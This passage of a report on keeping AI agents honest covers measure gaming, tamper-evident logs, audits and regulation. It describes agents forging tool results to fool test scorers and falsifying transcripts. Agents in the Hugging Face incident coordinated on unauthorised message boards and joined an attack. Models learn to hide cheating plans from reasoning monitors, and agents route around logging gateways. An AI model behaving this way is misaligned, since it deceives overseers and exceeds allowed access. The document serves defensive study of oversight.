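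A vendor wants to sell its agent and often designs the dashboard too. It can choose a flattering definition or publish the best of several test runs. GitLab's completion rate, for example, counts sessions as complete even when the agent finished without solving the problem. This definition is generous, but it has not been shown to be a case of gaming. The best measured evidence here of companies influencing reports about themselves comes from Indian factories that paid their own auditors.

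### Targets in the English health service

From 2001, the English health service gave each organisation a star rating based on about 50 measures, a few of which were key targets. Managers of poorly rated organisations risked public embarrassment and dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such system, so Bevan and Hood used them as a comparison.

| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming |
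|---|---|---|
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000; three years later the worst reached nearly 70% | A third of services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes |
| Emergency departments deal with patients within four hours | The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until staff could meet the target |
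| Patients wait no more than a set number of months for planned admission | By March 2003, almost nobody was waiting over a year | Spot checks found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 hospital organisations |

Loose definitions made gaming easier. Ambulance services decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

The most serious harm came from neglecting work outside the targets. Without falsifying any figures, one hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and that is probably an undercount.

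In the studies Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a measure. They can't say how common gaming was overall, because nobody systematically audited the data. They suspect the lack of audits suited the government, which could announce improvements without having to ask whether they were real.

### Teachers and surgeons

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt searched records from over 35,000 Chicago classrooms for two signs that teachers had changed pupils' answers on standardised tests. One was a jump in scores followed by unusually small gains the next year. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same correct answers to a run of hard questions. The two signs are largely unrelated in honest classrooms, so an excess of classrooms with both suggests cheating. Using this method, they found cheating in 4% to 5% of classrooms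 each year.

Cheating increased after the city started putting schools with low reading scores on probation and holding back pupils who failed. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, the two policies together raised the cheating rate on a given test by about 1.1 percentage points, roughly equal to the average rate across all classrooms. Cheating did not change significantly in classrooms with stronger pupils, who were in little danger of failing.

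In 2002, the city let the researchers retest some classes under conditions that ruled out cheating. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* gives the number as 117 classrooms, 76 of which were suspected of cheating.

| Classrooms | Gain on the ordinary test | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious, reading | 28.8 points | −16.2 |
| Large gains but normal answers, reading | 20.6 points | +0.5 |
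| Chosen at random, reading and maths | 14.5 points | −2.3 |

The retest is stronger evidence than the original statistics because it checked the result in a different way. Without the random group, a sceptic could say that scores always fall when pupils take a second test.

Surgeons can improve their reported results by avoiding high-risk patients. Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates made surgeons reluctant to operate on such patients. With a death rate of about 2%, one extra death changes a surgeon's annual figure dramatically. In 2003, David Dranove and colleagues found statistical evidence of this selection after New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on heart surgery. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but on balance health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

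### What applies to agents?

Reports on agents often share the features that made these schemes easy to game: a cut-off, a loose definition, and data from the party under review. The refund shop's dashboard had the last two, because it counted a request as completed once the agent closed the ticket. An agent that may hand cases to a person can also raise its success rate through selection, by handing over every foreign refund, just as a surgeon can avoid the sickest patients.

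People's motives for gaming measures carry over less well to agents. A hospital manager fears losing his job, but an agent has no salary or career, so any comparable pressure has to come from its training or instructions. Gaming could also be more widespread among agents. Cheating occurred in roughly one Chicago classroom in 20, whereas all copies of a model share the same training, so an update could introduce a new way of gaming a measure to all of the shop's agents at once.

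That uniformity also makes gaming easier to detect. The shop can run the same agent on the same 500 test cases twice, mentioning the measure in the instructions for only one of the runs, and compare the results, whereas nobody could rerun a hospital's year without the targets.

### When a reported signal becomes a training target

A developer may take a signal that is useful for monitoring, such as users' approval, and reward a model for raising it. Training then strengthens any behaviour that raises the signal, including behaviour the developer didn't intend. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI suspected a combination of changes, including one meant to make better use of user feedback. The exact cause is uncertain, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

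A model's written reasoning is a more important example for overseers, because it can reveal a plan to cheat before the agent acts. According to Ezell and colleagues, Baker and others found in 2025 that strongly penalising a model for writing down such plans can lead it to hide the misbehaviour. The monitor then raises fewer alarms while the agent goes on cheating. This is worse than having no penalty, because the overseer loses the warning and the lower alarm count is falsely reassuring.

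A developer can reduce this risk by hiding the reasoning from graders, so that rewards depend only on the agent's actions and final answer. This may not remove the pressure completely, since the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer. Graders could also still reward a false final answer. Monitoring that relies on written reasoning, like the system OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident, is useful only if training hasn't taught models to leave incriminating plans out of their reasoning.

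Tests for overclaiming could also be gamed. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic now scores its models for false claims of completion. If a developer trained a model to do well on such a test, its score might improve because its reports became more honest, or only because they avoided the phrases the test detects. A second test not used in training would help distinguish the two.

A measure can become less informative even if nobody trains on it. Suppose the refund shop tests 20 versions of an agent on 1,000 cases each and keeps the one with the highest success rate. If all 20 have a true rate of 97.4%, their measured rates will vary by about half a percentage point by chance, and the best will typically score about 98.3%. Its rate will fall back in real use, and the shop may wrongly conclude that the agent has deteriorated. Retesting the chosen version on new cases and reporting that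 score would prevent this.

### How often must someone check?

Suppose a manager gains g from a false report, auditors check a share p of all reports, and a manager they catch pays a penalty F. A false report then brings her g − pF on average, so she does better to be honest if:

p × F > g

If g is a bonus of 500 dollars and auditors check 5% of reports, the penalty must exceed 10,000 dollars to deter false reports. If auditors recognise only half the false reports they check, it must exceed 20,000 dollars. Few organisations could impose a penalty that large, so it makes more sense to check more reports or offer a smaller bonus.

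Checking everything isn't enough if the check is weak. Jacob and Levitt's method examined every classroom, but in a simulation where a teacher changed three answers for a quarter of the class, it caught only 4% of cases. At that rate, only a penalty more than 25 times the gain would deter a teacher from cheating on that scale.

The same inequality applies differently to a trained model. Suppose that during training a report of finished work earns 1 point and an honest admission of unfinished work earns 0.4, so a false claim gains 0.6. If graders check 10% of attempts, the penalty for a detected false claim must be more than 6 points, which brings its score below −5. Otherwise, false claims earn more on average, and training will tend to favour them even if the model never calculates the odds.

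This has several consequences:

- A penalty that the shop announces after training won't deter an agent the way it deters an employee. It can affect the agent only through its instructions or further training.
- If audited attempts look different from others, for example because they are shorter, the model may learn to be honest only in those.
- A penalty discourages whatever gets caught. If graders miss well-disguised false claims, training may favour better disguises.
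- Some training methods rescale or cap scores, so a rare but enormous penalty may have less effect than the arithmetic suggests.

For a model, it is safer to check many varied attempts accurately than to check a few and punish them severely. The original condition still applies to the operating team and the vendor, who can lose a bonus or a contract.

### Testing the countermeasures

The strongest evidence on independent reviewers comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state regulator. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Another agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning,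 and in the second year auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Auditors often put the false figure just below the limit, where it was less likely to attract attention. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful when the plant wasn't paying them, so the problem was largely the arrangement rather than a few dishonest auditors.

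Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the separate effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks are unknown. An operator that copied only one change might get much less benefit. For the refund shop, adopting all of them would mean that someone outside the operating team chooses the reviewers, pays them and has some of their work repeated.

In the Chicago data, teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat, though other differences between the schools may explain part of that. An agent that grades its own runs, or an operating team that writes the criteria for the AI reader, has a similar conflict of interest.

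Rotation looks weaker by itself. Gujarat already barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common. A new auditor had the same reason to please the plant. Switching AI readers may still help because an agent or team that has adapted to one reader's blind spots may not know another's, but none of these studies tested that.

Random audits can limit gaming as well as detect it. Bevan and Hood compare them to speed cameras: drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are working. The shop could tell its team that reviewers will check some refunds every week, without saying which ones.

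Paired measures work best when the second tracks what is most likely to be sacrificed to improve the first. The eye hospital needed to measure delayed follow-up appointments alongside its target for new appointments. The refund shop might pair the speed of refunds with the share that later prove improper, and the agents' success rate with the share of cases they pass to people. Adding measures indiscriminately does less good. The star ratings already included about 50 measures, and researchers found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

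A measure is more useful as a check when it isn't used to set rewards. Bevan and Hood illustrate this with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A later analysis of his records found that statistical monitoring would have identified him in 1988. If he had known the monitoring threshold, they argue, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. The shop could similarly keep an outcome check that engineers don't use to train agents or choose between versions.

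A reserved check can't help the team improve until someone reveals the results, and people reasonably object to secret standards. Bevan and Hood's compromise is to publish the procedure in advance and the details afterwards. Once engineers have used those details to change the agent, the shop needs new test cases.

### Can an imperfect measure still help?

A target can work even when people game it. In March 2003, almost no patients on English waiting lists had waited more than a year for planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Reported waits in those three countries had generally not improved. An LSE account of Bevan's work quotes Nicholas Timmins, who concludes that there is "no doubt" the English approach worked by making managers focus on waiting times. LSE was promoting its own research, but the difference between the countries is large.

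Bevan and Hood are more cautious, because the hospitals supplied the figures and nobody knows how much performance fell elsewhere. Patient surveys offer a partial check. In 2002–03, 69% of emergency patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department, and two years later 77% did. The hospitals reported 96% for the later year. If the two surveys are comparable, waits did get shorter, but the official figures made the service look much better than it was.

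It makes sense to compare an imperfect measure with the realistic alternative, which may be no measure at all. If a shop stopped counting improper refunds because staff might game the count, it would know less about its agents and have no reason to expect them to improve. The shop can keep the count on its dashboard, use an independent sample to estimate the count's error, and avoid paying bonuses based on the count when that error is large enough to determine who gets one.

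## How can the records be protected from alteration and omission?

Checking a count against an independent sample helps only if the records behind the sample are accurate and complete. At the refund shop, the harness writes the log and engineers can open the database that stores it. A fault in the harness could make the log wrong, and so could an engineer, by accident or on purpose.

### Four properties of a sound record

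A record is complete if it has an entry for every event of the kind it covers. It is independent if the agent cannot change the software that writes it or the place where it is stored. It is unaltered if every entry is still as the software wrote it, and true if its entries match what happened. A record can lack any one of these properties and still have the other three.

| Property that fails | How it could happen at the refund shop |
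|---|---|
| Complete | The harness stops logging for ten minutes during an update, and seven refunds leave no entry |
| Independent | An agent has permission to edit the log but never does |
| Unaltered | An engineer corrects a mistyped amount the next day and leaves no note of the change |
| True | The payment company accepts a refund, the harness logs it as paid, and the customer's bank later rejects it |

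If an agent was able to edit the log, an overseer can't distinguish an intact log from one the agent altered.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length. The same data always gives the same number. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two different pieces of data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

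hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry and H is the hash function. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for sealing records of agents' runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's earlier work on time-stamping documents.

A toy function makes the chain easy to check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 17, adds 31 times the refund in dollars, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from zero.

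| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 dollars | 17 × 0 + 31 × 60 = 1,860 | 860 |
| 2 | 900 dollars | 17 × 860 + 31 × 900 = 42,520 | 520 |
| 3 | 45 dollars | 17 × 520 + 31 × 45 = 10,235 | 235 |

Suppose someone hides the 900-dollar refund by changing it to 90. The hash of entry 2 should now be 410, but the log has 520. If the forger replaces 520 with 410, the hash of entry 3 should be 365, but the log has 235. The forger has to recalculate every hash from the edit to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log can do that easily, so the chain offers little protection unless an outsider knows that the last hash was 235.

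The toy function is far too weak for real use, since changing 900 to 1,900 still gives 520. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody could find a change that leaves the value the same by trial and error.

### Sequence numbers and outside copies

Numbering the entries in a log makes some omissions visible. If the log jumps from entry 1 to entry 3, entry 2 is missing. But an event that never received a number leaves no gap. Entries missing from the end of the log leave no gap either, so a reader won't notice them without knowing how many entries there should be.

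In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those to the last event because no later entry contained that event's hash. It also missed every fork, where an operator keeps two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows them to different people, because each version is valid by itself.

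Giving the latest hash to an outside party guards against forks. If the shop's auditor receives the hash 235 at noon, nobody can rewrite the morning's refunds without producing a different hash. The auditor doesn't need to see any customer data. If the auditor receives a hash every hour, someone who takes over the log at 12:59 can still rewrite the 59 minutes of entries since noon, and can write false ones from then on.

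Someone also has to check the copies. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) points out that tampering can't be detected in a log that nobody examines. Outside parties should also compare their copies, because a dishonest operator could send each of them a different hash.

### Merkle trees

To confirm one old refund with a plain chain, an auditor has to recalculate every hash from that refund to the outside copy. A Merkle tree shortens the work. Software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, covers the whole batch.

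To prove that a batch of eight refunds includes a particular one, the shop gives the auditor that refund and three hashes: one for the neighbouring refund, one for the neighbouring pair and one for the other half of the batch. The auditor combines them and compares the result with the root. Doubling the batch adds only one hash, so a week of 9,400 refunds needs 14. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the proof for one event at 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Their version of the tree also lets an auditor who has the roots from Monday and Friday verify that Friday's log contains all of Monday's entries unchanged.

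Certificate Transparency uses this design on a large scale. Website certificates, which vouch for a site's identity, go into public logs that operators can only add to. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, lets someone with a signed timestamp from a log later demand proof that the certificate is in it. Failure to supply the proof is evidence of a fault. *Right to History* (2026) proposes logging agents' actions in the same way. The refund shop could send each customer a signed receipt when an agent takes on a request, and the customer could use it to expose a missing entry. Receipts wouldn't help expose a missing entry for a payment that an agent made without a request, because nobody would hold a receipt for it.

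### The cost of protection

These measures need little processing time or storage. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. For the shop's 71,000 weekly tool calls, the full system would need about 3.4 seconds of processing and 36 megabytes of storage a week. The test workloads were mostly synthetic, but even many times that much processing and storage would not be a problem for the shop.

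*AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its hash-chained recording handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, or about 0.02 milliseconds per event. The recording took 93 times as long as adding items to a simple list, but the delay is small next to a single model call, which typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

The price of outside copies depends on who holds them. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that putting 1,000 hashes on a public blockchain would cost $2.30 on a cheap network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. At those rates, hourly copies would cost the shop about 39 cents a week on the cheap network or $1,157 a week on Ethereum. The researchers see a case for a blockchain mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. The shop has an auditor, so it can email each hash to the auditor for free.

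### False entries in a valid chain

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since an outsider received the hash, but not that they were true when the software wrote them or that it recorded every event. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with Aider, a harness for coding agents. They added a hash chain to its log and made the harness falsify the log by leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs. A ledger the researchers kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsehoods.

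Entries can also go missing without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, it dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs, and the remaining log looked orderly.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, a panel of people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the unaltered ones. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the unaltered ones.

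Agents can put false information into a record as they create it. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found small falsifications by agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. The investigators saw no successful edits to the original record afterwards, so a hash chain would probably have verified those transcripts despite the false content. Investigators should therefore compare transcripts with independent records rather than treat them as conclusive evidence of what an agent did.

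### Keeping a second record

Dai and colleagues used language models to review the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Their own ledger records the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. Software compares the ledger with the harness's log to find events that the log omits, as well as log entries that may be invented because the ledger has no matching record.

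In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It flagged no invented entries in 84 clean records, though it found SWE-agent's missing replies. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records, until the researchers added more exceptions to the rules. An operator should expect to make similar adjustments for its own software.

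A second record works best when it captures the effect of an action, such as money leaving an account. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model, so the log and the model traffic contained the same false result. The ledger revealed the change in all 11 affected runs because it had separately recorded how the test program ended.

### Matching the agents' log against payments

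The refund shop already has such a record, because the payment company lists every payment. To let the shop match this list to the log, the harness should attach a unique number to each refund call and the payment company should store it. The shop then has to compare individual refunds rather than totals, because if the log is missing seven payments and has seven entries with no payment, both lists have the same length.

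| Mismatch | What it may mean | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment without a log entry | The agent paid outside the logged route, the log lost an entry, or a person used the agent's account | Find out which account and program made the payment |
| Log entry without a payment | The payment is pending, it failed later, or the entry is false | Wait for the payment deadline, then contact the customer |
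| Different amounts | A currency error, an unrecorded change by a supervisor, or an edit to the log | Compare the order, the approval and the hash |
| Different recipients | A misdirected refund or a false entry | Try to stop the payment and alert security staff |
| Two payments for one entry | The agent tried again after a slow reply | Recover one payment |

A mismatch between records shows that at least one is wrong or incomplete, but not which one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mail system shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's signed log shows three. If people also use the account, an auditor can't tell who sent the fourth email. The shop can avoid this problem by giving its agents a payment account that staff can't use.

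Suppose that of the 47 refunds in week 2 without a full event record, 7 have no entry and 40 have an entry that lacks the approval. *Auditable Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between actions missing from a log and actions logged in too little detail to reconstruct. For the 40, the shop should check the system where supervisors give approvals. If that system's records are complete and contain no approval for a refund, the agent broke the rule. If the records for the hour of the refund are lost, the shop can't tell whether it did. Zhao would call that case undecidable and report the lost records as a separate fault.

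Matching payments won't show whether a customer was entitled to a refund, since an improper refund would appear in both records. It also doesn't cover actions that involve no money, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger. For those, the shop needs another independent record, such as the log of a mail gateway that every message must pass through.

But agents may be able to bypass a gateway. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested two agent systems that had a gateway but still had their built-in tools for commands, files and the web switched on. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The shop should therefore disable any other route to the same action before relying on a gateway's log.

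### Who may delete or redact records?

Some deletions are legitimate, for example when a customer asks the shop to erase her conversation. But neither the agents nor the team that operates them should be able to delete records of their own conduct. A privacy officer could approve each deletion and an administrator from another team could carry it out. The log should then show both names, the reason for the deletion and which records were affected.

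Removing an entry would break the chain, so the shop can store conversations separately and put only their hashes in the chain. It can then delete a conversation and leave its hash in place. The hash should also cover a random value that the shop deletes with the conversation. Otherwise, someone could recover a short item, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible number until one matched.

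Kodathala's system encrypts the content and clears it on request but keeps the row. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, the operator destroys the encryption key, which makes any remaining encrypted copies unreadable. The operator has to deal with the key for the whole batch, because anyone who has it can recreate the keys for individual events. The researchers don't claim that this satisfies privacy law. For routine expiry, Crosby and Wallach describe a way to prove that a log's operator deleted only the entries an agreed rule allowed, such as order look-ups older than 90 days.

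The shop should redact only a copy of the records and note what it removed and why. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident is a useful precedent. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, and the report states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

### Keeping records after an incident

Routine deletion should stop as soon as anyone suspects an incident. If the shop deletes conversations after 30 days and discovers a fault that began 25 days ago, it will delete the first affected conversations in five days. The person who opens the incident report should be able to suspend deletion immediately. Someone outside the operating team should decide when to resume it, after the investigation and any customer claims have ended.

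Suspending deletion can't restore records that have already been deleted. OpenAI didn't document its agent's June visit to the Medicare portal until August, so a 30-day retention limit could have erased the transcript before anyone knew it mattered.

Engineers may replace the agent's version, instructions and permissions while fixing the fault, so the shop should save these along with the logs and transcripts. It should also ask the payment company to keep its records, because the company may delete them on its own schedule. Before the investigation begins, the shop should remove the agents' access to the stored evidence, hash the originals and send the hashes to its auditor. Investigators can then work on copies and show that the originals haven't changed.

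## What must go to regulators, and what can outside auditors verify?

Even if a company keeps sound records of its agents, outsiders learn what the records contain only if a law requires a report or the company lets someone inspect them. The main legal duties so far concern high-risk uses of AI and the developers of the largest models, so few would apply to the refund shop.

### Legal duties and deadlines

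| Rule | Duty and deadline | Applies from | Covers agents used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Keep logs for at least six months, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it in use | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Yes, if the use is high-risk |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents in high-risk systems | Provider tells the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, 10 if someone has died, 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure | In practice, the same dates | Yes, if the use is high-risk |
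| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Doubtful if the model was never on the market |
| EU code of practice for those models (voluntary) | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 2025 | Doubtful, for the same reason |
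| California SB 53, incidents | Developer tells the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 | Yes |
| California SB 53, internal use | Large developers send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule | January 2026 | Yes, this duty is only about internal use |
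| New York RAISE Act | Large developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Probably |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Any company reports a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 2018 | Yes |

The last row is the most likely to affect the refund shop. If an agent sends one customer's address to another customer, the shop may have three days to report it, just as it would if an employee had sent it.

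The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk mainly because of its use, and its list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications but not handling refunds. If the shop used an agent to sort applications, it would have to keep the agent's logs for at least six months, so deleting them after 30 days would be illegal. Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. The Microsoft studies show how hard it is to guarantee the first two.

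These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU law, postponed them. Once they apply, a company can send an incomplete first report and fill in the details later, which suits incidents that take months to understand.

For AI laboratories, a more important gap is that the rules for general-purpose models may not cover models used only internally. According to The Next Web, the duty to report serious incidents begins when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only. The Act's preamble supports this reading, since it exempts some models that a company uses purely for its own processes. But the duty may still apply to part of the incident, because METR attributes about 5% of the agents in the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. A court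 or the AI Office would have to decide whether that share is enough to trigger the duty.

California's law covers internal models, but it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control over a model counts if it leads to death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents did forge tool results, mainly to fool the software that scored their tests, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that qualifies.

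Most of these deadlines also start when the company learns of the incident. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email but still 69 days after the visit. That report would have gone to a regulator, and the AI laws in the table don't generally require a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered.

California requires reports but no outside audit. Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring audits.

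### Agent registers and near-misses in British finance

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has taken a less prescriptive approach. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents to help monitor and manage them. It also warns that adding human review can give firms false comfort and become a box-ticking exercise.

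The FCA's publication includes 20 short case studies, which are illustrative and create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Existing rules still apply. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the FCA expects boards to receive regular information on how their AI systems perform. A month later, the FCA told senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of AI in their part of the business, and said it could fine or prosecute firms that break existing rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*.

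A register of agents is necessary because an auditor cannot sample the runs of an agent that nobody has listed. A useful entry would give the person responsible for the agent, its version, the accounts it can use, its limits and the location of its logs. The auditor could then look for unregistered agents by comparing the register with the payment company's list of accounts.

The FCA's plans for incident reporting may matter more. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. The alert at OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, shows why near-misses are worth reporting. A rule that covered only serious harm would not have required a report in June, when one could have been most useful.

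In the FCA's latest survey with the Bank of England, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make. These firms may not be typical of the sector.

### What an audit report must state

Suppose an auditor reports that she "reviewed the refund shop's agents and found no significant problems". A reader can't tell whether she read ten transcripts or 10,000, who chose them, or what she would have considered significant. For her report to be usable, she needs to answer eight questions. The table shows possible answers for the refund shop alongside those for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which METR and Redwood Research published in August 2026.

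| Item | A usable audit of the refund shop | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Did agents follow the refund policy? | Seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why |
| Access | Logs, transcripts and the payment company's records, but not the agents' instructions | Transcripts with the agents' reasoning, message-board data and nine researchers, but not the main model |
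| Period | 1 July to 30 September | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July or later |
| Method | Compare each refund with the order, the policy and the payment | AI readers searched the transcripts, and people checked selected passages |
| Sample | 309 refunds that the auditor drew at random from the payment company's list | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI found with searches |
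| Findings | 12 of the 300 refunds she could check lacked proof of purchase | About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
| Withheld | Nine refunds in a legal dispute | Non-public details, including some about how OpenAI trained the main model |
| Who paid | The shop, at a fee fixed in advance | No fee, but about $400,000 in free computing credits |

With these answers, a reader can judge how reliable the findings are. In the shop's case, 12 out of 300 is 4%, and with a random sample of that size the true rate is probably between 2% and 7%. The shop issues about 122,000 refunds a quarter, so between 2,500 and 8,500 of them may lack proof of purchase. Even if all nine withheld cases were faulty, the rate in the sample would rise only to 21 out of 309, or 6.8%. Readers can calculate this only because the report says how many cases the shop withheld.

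The auditor drew her sample from the payment company's list because the shop's log may be missing some refunds.

### How the Hugging Face investigation worked

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the terms on 29 July and planned for two days at OpenAI's offices. The first set of transcripts, about 285, came from a search for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for every agent that had touched the main message board. The investigators already had some of these transcripts.

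The extra data changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a term in many of the messages, was the name of an agent. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. A later agent with a similar name had handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. If the investigators had stopped after two days, they would have misunderstood how the agents organised themselves.

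OpenAI set the dates, and said it chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator access to the software-storage service that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. These limits are reasonable for a study of that one attack, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The seven days that supplied nearly all the data make up about an eighth of the period from May to 19 July.

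The seven questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The answer was partly yes, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to break into by permitted means, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The investigators had no mandate to ask how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how much worse the agents might have behaved in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI had responded.

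OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They did not see OpenAI's own account of the incident before it was published, and they could not confirm it.

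### How independent was it?

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already said that outside researchers conducting a full investigation should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the events, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also test what happens when parts of the training data are left out. METR thought this could take weeks or months. In August it got most of the transcripts and some of the interviews. It could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. The training data was out of scope.

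Critics have objected to almost every one of these terms. Some say that three people with six days, a short list of questions and a window of a few weeks could never have found the cause. Others say that an investigation is not independent if the company under review can edit the report and decide whether the same people may return after the next incident. Another view is that the investigators should have refused and said why. Critics also object that the investigators depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the transcripts. Several critics praise the investigators' work and blame OpenAI for the terms.

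METR admits in its report that it needs good working relationships with AI companies and was "consciously aware" that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It says these concerns affected its judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but that it stands by its substantive claims. It also says OpenAI was forthcoming and supplied more data when asked.

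The admission is unusual and makes the report more useful, because readers know to check the tone and emphasis against the evidence. But it also confirms the critics' main point, that the pressure exists whenever access depends on an invitation, even if nobody at OpenAI makes a threat. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more truthful after the factories they audited stopped choosing and paying them, which suggests that this kind of dependence can matter a great deal. However, auditors there had often been reporting false readings, and nobody has shown anything similar here.

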